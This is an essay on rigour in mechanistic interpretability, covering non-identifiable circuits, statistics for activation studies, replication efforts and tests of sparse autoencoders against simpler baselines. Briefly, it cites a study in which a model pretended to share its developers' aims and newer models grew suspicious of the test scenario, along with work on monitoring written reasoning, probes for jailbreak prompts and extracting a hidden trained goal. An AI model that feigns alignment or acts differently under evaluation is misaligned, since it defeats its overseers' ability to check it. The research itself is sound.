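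### Several explanations that all pass

Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is either 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the one containing only B and the one containing both.

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small and play identical roles. A researcher who happens to test A first could report that A performs the task and B is irrelevant, and another who starts with B could report the opposite.

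Further interventions can separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts when the input is 0:

| Explanation | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The network's actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Statisticians call a problem like the original one non-identifiable, because the evidence doesn't single out one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, reported in 2025 that the problem is common in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Many incompatible explanations passed the tests, whether researchers started from circuits or from algorithms, and some of them were explanations of random networks. Even when researchers selected for both faithfulness and small size, many circuits remained. *Mechanistic Interpretability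 as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) connects this with the way circuits in language models can change when researchers vary the data or the settings.

The example with A and B is easy because the researcher knows which parts to force. In a language model, a backup pathway may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. The completeness test for the Mary and John circuit has the same problem.

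### A common diagnosis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of these failures to non-identifiability, but separates it from three other problems:

- The result may depend on the particular sample or random seed.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network badly.
- The researcher may measure one thing and claim another, such as reporting that a probe can predict a property as evidence that the network computes it.

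More data helps with the first problem, but a researcher still can't choose between A and B without intervening on them separately.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network and judge it by its predictions. Before starting, the researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to score errors. The score for an explanation $e$ is its average error,

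$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

where $D$ measures how different two answers are. Suppose that inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common. Half of the questions leave the network alone, a quarter force A to 1 and a quarter force B to 1. The explanation "only A matters" is wrong when B is forced and the input is 0, so its error is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. "Only B matters" has the same error, and "both matter" has none. If the researcher had asked only about the undisturbed network, all three would have scored 0.

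The researcher should then report the error, the uncertainty, the results on control networks, and every explanation that fits equally well. If A and B can't be separated, the researcher should conclude only that either is enough. Interchange intervention accuracy also fits this scheme, because it equals 1 minus the average error over a set of swaps.

Some researchers would blame these failures on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them. *The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as weaker probes and random baselines, are ordinary statistical remedies rediscovered one at a time. Others think that a network really does implement one algorithm, but they need identifiability too, because they have to find evidence that singles out that algorithm. Simplicity can rule out some candidates, but it can't distinguish between A and B.

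Under this framework, researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they already believe, as long as they disclose the choice. Listing every explanation that fits is also unrealistic when studying a large language model, so most researchers will have to name and test a few serious rivals. The framework exempts exploratory work.

Each illusion has a check that a researcher can run before publishing:

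| Apparent finding | What may really produce it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top examples share a meaning | Similar texts lie together at the edge of one dataset | Use several datasets, random directions and annotators who don't know which texts are random |
| A probe predicts a property very accurately | The probe has memorised the answers or used a shortcut | Train the same probe on a control task that allows the same shortcut |
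| Patching one direction changes the behaviour as expected | The patch activates a dormant pathway | Patch the whole component, then remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again |
| A method finds plausible features or high accuracy in a trained network | The structure was already in the input or the word vectors | Run the method on random networks and report the difference |
| A small circuit reproduces the behaviour | Other, incompatible circuits also reproduce it | Look for rival circuits and intervene where their predictions differ |

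## Controls, statistics and replication

Each check in the table above guards against one known illusion. The guides also give general rules of evidence, which can help researchers catch mistakes they didn't anticipate. Nanda, who has the fullest list, tells researchers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to refute it.

### Rules of evidence and the reasons for them

Nanda recommends setting a five-minute timer before testing a hypothesis and listing the ways it could be false. Suppose a researcher thinks that a direction in a model's activations represents whether a statement is true. The direction might instead track whether the statement contains "not", or how common its wording is. Each alternative suggests an experiment, such as testing the direction on true statements that contain "not". It also helps to imagine an obnoxious sceptic and ask what evidence would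 answer all their objections. Nanda adds that minor claims that are already plausible may not be worth this effort.

Researchers should show randomly chosen examples as well as their favourites, because almost any claim has some examples that support it. Suppose an SAE feature labelled "basketball" is active on 1,000 passages, and 600 of them are about basketball. A researcher could easily find ten that fit the label, but if they picked ten at random, the chance that all ten would fit is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. Nanda accepts putting the random examples in an appendix, and wants random samples of the dataset there too.

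A new method also has to beat a simpler baseline. A steering vector that makes a model cheerful has little practical use if asking for cheerfulness in the system prompt works better. The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Suppose 50 settings of a method are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 50 will score about 4.5 points above the average, so it will probably beat an equally good baseline that the researcher ran only once.

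Nanda's advice to write down predictions before the decisive experiments is an informal version of preregistration, in which scientists publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The results could contradict a prediction made beforehand, unlike an explanation chosen afterward to fit them.

Researchers should try simple explanations first. If ablating the first MLP layer stops a model from naming Michael Jordan's sport, the layer might store facts about athletes, or it might matter for every input. Researchers can check the second explanation in minutes by ablating the layer on a few unrelated prompts. A result may also come from a bug. When an AI tool has written most of the code for a key experiment, Nanda recommends writing the code again by hand before publishing.

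### Taking a method apart

If a method has several parts, the researcher should remove each in turn to see whether it is needed. Nanda's example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a 2024 method for making a model forget hazardous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. By his account, the original paper claimed that RMU relied on a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector was so long that it broke the model.

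Later papers confirm only part of this story. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the vector as random by design. During training, RMU pushes the model's activations on text about the unwanted subject toward

$$y = c\,u$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ sets the length of the target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) supports Nanda on length, since its analysis suggests that unlearning works when $c$ is greater than the length of the model's original activations on that text. But if the published method already used a random vector, Nanda may be remembering an earlier version.

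To separate the two explanations, a researcher could test a meaningful vector and a random one, each at ordinary length and at great length. If both vectors work only at great length, length explains the effect.

The direction may still affect other behavior. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one meant to represent truth. The model still forgot the hazardous material, but it also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully. Someone who measured only forgetting would have missed this improvement.

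A method's name can suggest a property the method lacks. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU's random direction for offering no control over meaning, and replaces it with a "directional misdirection vector" whose entries are each 1 or −1. But the method samples each entry independently, so the new direction has no obvious meaning either. If the method works better than RMU, the reason may be another part, such as the map that selects which features to change.

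### How many positive results are false

Two calculations show why these rules matter. Both are illustrations with assumed numbers, not estimates for the field.

Testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small at a 5 per cent threshold would produce 7.2 false positives on average even if no head mattered. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is more than 99.9 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00035 here. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5 per cent or less, but makes weak effects easier to miss. During exploration, it may be better to keep the 5 per cent threshold and use new prompts to retest the heads that pass. On average, 0.36 of the 7.2 false positives would pass again.

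In the second calculation, 10 per cent of the hypotheses that a researcher tests are true. The test detects a true one 80 per cent of the time (its power) and wrongly supports a false one 20 per cent of the time. The share of positive results that are true is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 31\%$$

A 20 per cent false-positive rate may seem high, but someone who tries four independent analyses at the 5 per cent level and reports whichever works has a rate of about 19 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

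| Hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate | Positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |

Nanda claims that exciting results are more likely than others to be false, because most true results are dull while a fair number of false ones are exciting. The table supports this claim if "exciting" means surprising, since a surprising hypothesis seemed unlikely beforehand and so belongs in the first row. But a result can also be exciting because it would be useful, like a reliable lie detector, and usefulness alone doesn't make a claim less probable. Researchers may still be tempted to try more analyses in pursuit of a useful result, which raises the false-positive rate.

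The table also shows that a stricter test can make up for an unlikely hypothesis, so an exciting result is a reason to test more strictly. A second independent test with the same error rates would raise the share of true results from 31 to 64 per cent. However, the second test has to be able to fail for different reasons than the first. For example, a patch that works through a dormant pathway will work again on new prompts, so repeating it on new prompts is not an independent test.

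### Statistical habits for studying activations

Paul Bogdan, a psychologist and neuroscientist who trained under Nanda, gives more specific advice in *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*. He first recommends aiming for p-values below 0.001, rather than the 0.05 that researchers often accept. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect.

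Bogdan cites attempts to repeat psychology experiments, in which 74 per cent of main findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. He also points out that if a study has 80 per cent power, only about a quarter of its significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05, so a paper in which most of them do is suspicious. The psychology figures may not carry over to interpretability, where he thinks researchers have little incentive to manipulate their p-values. But more data is usually easy to get in interpretability, so his stricter standard is easier to meet there.

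Bogdan's most important warning is that activations from the same response resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens from 50 responses don't amount to 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. To illustrate this, he recorded the activations at every token while a small reasoning model answered 50 questions, then trained a simple classifier to tell which response each token came from. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. He suspected an error because the figure was so high, but another kind of classifier still reached 65 per cent.

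If tokens from one response appear in both the training and the test data, a probe meant to detect whether a model will answer correctly could instead identify the response and output the correctness label it had in training. Keeping all tokens from a response on the same side of the split, or using only one token from each response, prevents this.

Pooling related data can also make a chance result look certain. Suppose two measurements go together in 11 of 20 responses and in opposite directions in the other nine. With 10,000 data points per response, a pooled analysis would treat these as 110,000 independent points in favour and 90,000 against. Counting responses is more sensible, and 11 or more out of 20 would happen by chance about 41 per cent of the time. In a study with 20 responses, Bogdan and his colleagues calculated the correlation for each response separately and found that 18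 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 18 or more would be positive about once in 5,000 tries.

Confounds, outside factors that influence both measurements, are harder to deal with. A token's position in the text can affect many activations at once, and these effects are rarely linear, so an ordinary linear correction may remove only part of them. Bogdan warns that if a rough correction shrinks an effect by a third or a half, a better one might remove it completely. For complicated analyses, he recommends shuffling the labels at the start and repeating the whole procedure more than 100 times to see what results it produces from meaningless data.

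Bogdan is relaxed about most other statistical assumptions. One commenter objected that standard tests of correlation can be badly wrong when data don't follow a bell curve, and suggested the bootstrap, in which a researcher draws many new samples from the existing data and sees how much the result varies. Bogdan replied that he had mainly been thinking of comparisons between two groups, and suggested correlating ranks instead of raw values.

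Better statistics can't help if the researcher measures the wrong thing, as with the black-and-white labels in the early Othello study. In their Transformer Circuits Thread essay, Olah and Jermyn warn that researchers in a young field don't yet know which summary statistics to use.

### Which published circuits pass

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

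- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do as well as the full model, so each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

Removing almost any connection changes the output slightly, so the minimality test needs a standard for "unnecessary". Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. They count a connection in the original circuit as unnecessary if the data show that, in too many comparisons, removing it has no more effect than removing one from a random path. They used the Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

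They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the right answer was available.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
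| Mary and John, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years of a war, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit found in a trained model passed all three tests. The researchers could remove 20 per cent of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little change in faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model, so they were far from arbitrary.

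A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. A circuit passes the first two tests unless the data show that it falls short, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the tests pass a bad circuit. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest could pass.

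Their results also cast doubt on judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes. When they replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 Small circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, which includes the circuit. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Shi and colleagues tested fixed circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues asked whether researchers would find the same circuit again with slightly different data. They used attribution patching and related methods on three language tasks, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare circuits with connections $E_1$ and $E_2$, they calculated the Jaccard index:

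$$J = \frac{\text{number of connections in both } E_1 \text{ and } E_2}{\text{number of connections in either}}$$

Two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or about 0.56. That was also the average when the researchers bootstrapped the data, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts and repeating the whole search on each:

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average share of prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
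|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Reusing old prompts may cause more variation than writing new ones because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals, so it is less varied than a fresh dataset of the same size. The first row may therefore exaggerate how much circuits would change if another team collected its own data.

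Settings had an even larger effect in some cases. For the task about years, two versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. The difference in size explains part of the low index, which could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

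The team also measured the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 Small. A connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt, often with a standard deviation of about half its average. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error would then be only 5 per cent of the average, so this variation alone needn't make a circuit unstable. But the fast approximation was noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. The search also uses a cut-off to select connections, so a small change in a connection's score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

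Some of the results are less worrying than they look. On the Mary and John task, every circuit found in the instruction-tuned Llama model disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between such poor circuits are weak evidence about whether a good one would be stable. The Jaccard index also weights all connections equally, so it could be low even if the important connections are stable and only minor ones change.

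Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of every circuit, using at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also advise trying other settings, varying the strength of the intervention, and saying so if the mechanism appears only under particular choices.

### Auditing and repeating studies

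Someone also has to check whether researchers follow these rules. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into a paper, and revise them at any time. Researchers would then turn the most useful lessons into shared guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it depends on. For example, if a way of ablating attention heads turned out to be misleading, auditors could find the later studies that relied on it.

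Lan and colleagues compare their proposed reporting guidelines with MIAME, a standard in biology that sets out what researchers must report about certain gene experiments. They want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, because a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. They also propose a platform for criticism, much of which already exists but is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. They admit that the platform would be much less useful if researchers didn't contribute regularly.

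Replication has begun on a small scale. In *zroe1's Shortform*, Zephaniah Roe complained that he and his colleagues were struggling to reproduce several well-received AI safety papers. He called one mostly false and said its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific evaluation, but he declined to name it, so nobody else can assess the accusation. He thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One commenter replied that many papers replicate only in part, and that how much this matters depends on what they claimed.

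In the summer of 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for repeating AI safety experiments. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring models' written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, which is more capable than the models in the original study. The fellows found incomplete code and settings that differed from the published ones. Once they had a working replication, testing a new model usually cost between $0 and $5,000, but writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. The examples in the post mostly concern what models do or write, so they provide little evidence about how often claims about circuits or features can be replicated.

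Rerunning an experiment on a newer model also tests the original finding less directly than repeating it on the same model, because a different result may mean that the first study was wrong or that the models differ. One commenter gave the example of a well-known experiment in which a model pretended to share its developers' aims. Newer models were trained on the paper and become suspicious when researchers use the same scenario. Roe replied that private datasets could help with the most important experiments, but would take a lot of work.

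All of this could slow down exploration. If one search for a circuit takes ten minutes, 100 bootstrap samples take almost 17 hours, which is too slow for following up a hunch. Lan and colleagues think that free-form work was right for a new field and that standards should only now begin to replace it. A sensible compromise is to explore quickly on one set of prompts, keep another set untouched, and run the slow checks only on claims that will appear in the write-up. Sharing code and data takes more time, but Nanda still recommends it where practical, preferably after checking that the code runs on a fresh machine.

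## What sparse autoencoders taught about measuring progress

A research programme can go wrong if its researchers measure progress badly, even when each study has good controls. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a well-documented case. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic science. In 2025, after disappointing results on practical tasks, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

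### How researchers train an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $z$, one for each element of the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the simplest version, $f$ replaces negative values with zero, which leaves most elements inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one element. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 elements on activations of only 2,304 numbers each.

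Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of active elements and the strength of their activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some newer designs directly control the number of active elements, which researchers call L0.

The SAE with the lowest loss doesn't always have the right features. Suppose a model represents "basketball" as (1, 0) and "retired" as (0, 1), and its activation for a retired basketball player is (3, 4). An SAE with those two elements reconstructs the activation perfectly with strengths 3 and 4, so if $\lambda$ is 0.1, its loss is 0.7. Another SAE has a single element for "retired basketball player", with direction (0.6, 0.8). It also reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a strength of 5, so its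 loss is only 0.5. If the combination is common enough in the training text, the SAE may learn this element even though the model represents the two properties separately.

### Loss recovered at a given sparsity

To test how much a reconstruction preserves, researchers insert $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the language model is running and measure how well it still predicts text. They usually compare the result with zero ablation:

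$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

If the model's loss is 2 normally, 2.1 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the SAE recovers 99 per cent of the loss. An SAE can improve this score by using more elements, so researchers compare designs at the same L0. A design that recovers more loss at every L0 counts as better.

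This comparison shows which SAE is the better compressor, but not what anyone can do with it. In the example, the average increase of 0.1 could come from a small increase on every token or from an increase of 5 on one token in 50, and those rarer tokens might be the ones a safety researcher cares about. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team found designs that improved the metric, but could not say how small the error had to be or how to use it to learn what SAEs can do. The team thinks it learned little in the first six months about its real question, which was whether SAEs could give an interpretable representation of any activation.

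Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, point out that interpretability scores can be similarly misleading when averaged over all elements. In the usual scoring method, a language model writes a label for an element and then uses the label to predict where the element is active. If an SAE has 9,900 perfectly interpretable elements, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 meaningless ones, each active on one token in ten, the plain average is 99 per cent. Weighting each element by how often it is active gives 9 per cent. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both.

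### Good scores without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the true features. They generated each activation by adding about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active elements for each activation, recovered 43 per cent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. The task was therefore possible, but you couldn't tell from good reconstruction which SAE had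 succeeded.

They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs random, which is different from training SAEs on networks with random weights. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. One such SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version, and did at least as well on a test of editing facts.

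This control is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Completely fixed random directions did worse on most of the tests. They explained 58 per cent of the variance for one SAE design, compared with 85 per cent after full training, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts for another, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. However, they matched the fully trained SAE when a probe used the single best element to detect a concept, because some of the tens of thousands of elements will correlate with the concept by chance.

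### Probes for harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters outside interpretability research. They expected an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe restricted to a few SAE elements would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence.

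They trained the probes on activations from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, text added to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. To test whether the probes generalised, they used another 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

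The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE element couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 elements fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

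Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the prompts were familiar, but 0.048 lower when they were unfamiliar. A loss like this could easily fail to show up in an average reconstruction score.

The test was also somewhat unfair to SAEs. While building the dataset, the team noticed that one of the elements that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which also helped the linear probe by preventing it from learning them. The linear probe was almost perfect, so SAEs could hardly do better. Smith and colleagues now doubt whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten it, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination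 of a few concepts.

### More than a hundred datasets

One task might have been badly chosen, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each SAE probe, they selected the elements, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

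They compared the methods using an approach they called a "quiver of arrows". A researcher picks the baseline that does best on validation data and records its score on separate test data, then repeats the process with the SAE probes added to the choices. If the test score doesn't rise, the SAE probes have added nothing, even if they sometimes look best on the validation data. Where the validation data would be unreliable, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

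| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight fall in the average score |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No average improvement |
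| Unfamiliar inputs | Translations, altered names and harder examples, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

An element for mentions of living rooms looked perfectly interpretable, detecting the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the element wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English, but the element didn't represent the concept in general.

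Stronger baselines also shrank an apparent success. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each element's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, rather than only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the baselines still used only the last token, and when the team added one that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. The team had wanted SAEs to win, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline.

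### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model toward them. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for SAE elements. For detection, a language model wrote passages with and without each concept. For steering, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing the concept into its answer. Another language model rated the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency, each from 0 to 2, and the researchers combined the ratings as

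$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A fluent, relevant answer with a weak trace of the concept scores 1.5 (1 for the concept and 2 each for fluency and relevance), but one that leaves the concept out scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
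| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE element with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE element chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The simple vector made by subtracting averages beat SAEs on both tasks, and prompting was by far the best at steering. But the last two rows show that much of the detection failure came from bad labels. With labelled examples to guide the choice of element, SAEs did almost as well as the other methods. Simple word counts did too, so the detection task can't have required much understanding of the model. Choosing elements better didn't improve steering. Accurate detection didn't improve steering in general either, since the linear probe detected accurately but steered worse than the SAEs.

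Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the problem with labels. They matched SAE elements to the tags people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, these elements steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. On the concept rating alone, they nearly matched prompting.

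This weakens the claim that SAEs can't steer, but not the case for trying simpler methods first. Jørgensen and Hansen selected promising elements, partly by a measure of how strongly each one affects the output. They also compared their results with the published LoRA score instead of running LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting did better on these concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have done better too.

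### What SAEs found without being told where to look

All of these tests started with a known target, but the best cases for SAEs are those where researchers didn't have one. The clearest example is *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Obeso and Ferrando describe features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. A supervised probe could detect the same property, but only after someone suspected that the model represents it and collected examples where the model can and can't recall facts.

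The two other cases Google DeepMind names are extracting a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model and discovering that models can plan ahead without writing the plan down. SAEs were also useful for finding faults in datasets. Besides the question marks, they showed that the AI-written texts in one collection ended in a full stop more often than the human-written ones. An element that responded mainly to punctuation could separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82.

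Using SAEs for discovery also requires comparison with baselines. In the search for the hidden goal, semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same punctuation problem by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it was most active. But they tried this after an SAE had shown them the problem, so their result shows that a probe can reveal such a fault, not that a researcher would have noticed it with the probe alone. An SAE also separates several clues that a single probe would mix together, and Neuronpedia already has labels for many SAE elements.

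These successes are harder to count than wins on a benchmark. A list of discoveries doesn't show how often researchers looked through SAE elements without finding anything.

### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

The Google DeepMind team changed course based on more than one experiment. Smith and colleagues considered their own results discouraging but not sufficient reason, and gave more weight to the overall pattern, which included other groups' poor results on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing tasks on which SAEs beat baselines. The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, but AxBench came from a different group.

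The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. It kept them as a tool for exploration but moved on to other work, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Looking back on 2024, it blamed its slow progress on comparing reconstruction and sparsity instead of testing SAEs on outside tasks. This explanation is plausible. The team had predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better, and the probing experiment showed that this was mostly wrong, which no reconstruction score could have shown. However, earlier tests would have used earlier SAEs, and a bad result might only have led the team to work on better designs.

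### Objections and later results

Some objections are that SAEs are compared unfairly with prompting and supervised probes. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a hard baseline to beat, and a supervised probe has labels that an SAE never sees. These are good reasons not to dismiss SAEs as a scientific tool, but they don't make SAEs a better choice for someone who needs to detect harmful requests and has a few thousand labelled examples.

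Others expect better designs to solve the problem. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce feature absorption, a fault in which an element for "basketball" might stay inactive on "Michael Jordan" because a more specific element for Jordan already covers it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend in probing performance under standard conditions that wasn't statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

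Results from 2026 give little sign of a breakthrough on probing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new design with a standard SAE that had almost the same sparsity and reconstruction error. With probes limited to five elements, the new design's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.007 lower in all ten repetitions. This was a pilot with one pair of SAEs on a small model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents another way of learning a dictionary and tests it on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. The new method performs close to the strongest SAEs and sometimes better, but the paper compares it with SAEs, not with ordinary probes.

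A further objection is that a method can be scientifically useful without beating a baseline, because a researcher who wants to know what a model represents isn't trying to build the best classifier. Jørgensen and Hansen make a version of this argument. They call steering with SAE elements "controlled damage" and think it unsuitable for products, but value it as a causal test of whether a label is right. This use is reasonable but requires a different measure of success, such as whether the label correctly predicts the effect of steering. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly beats versions with random parts.

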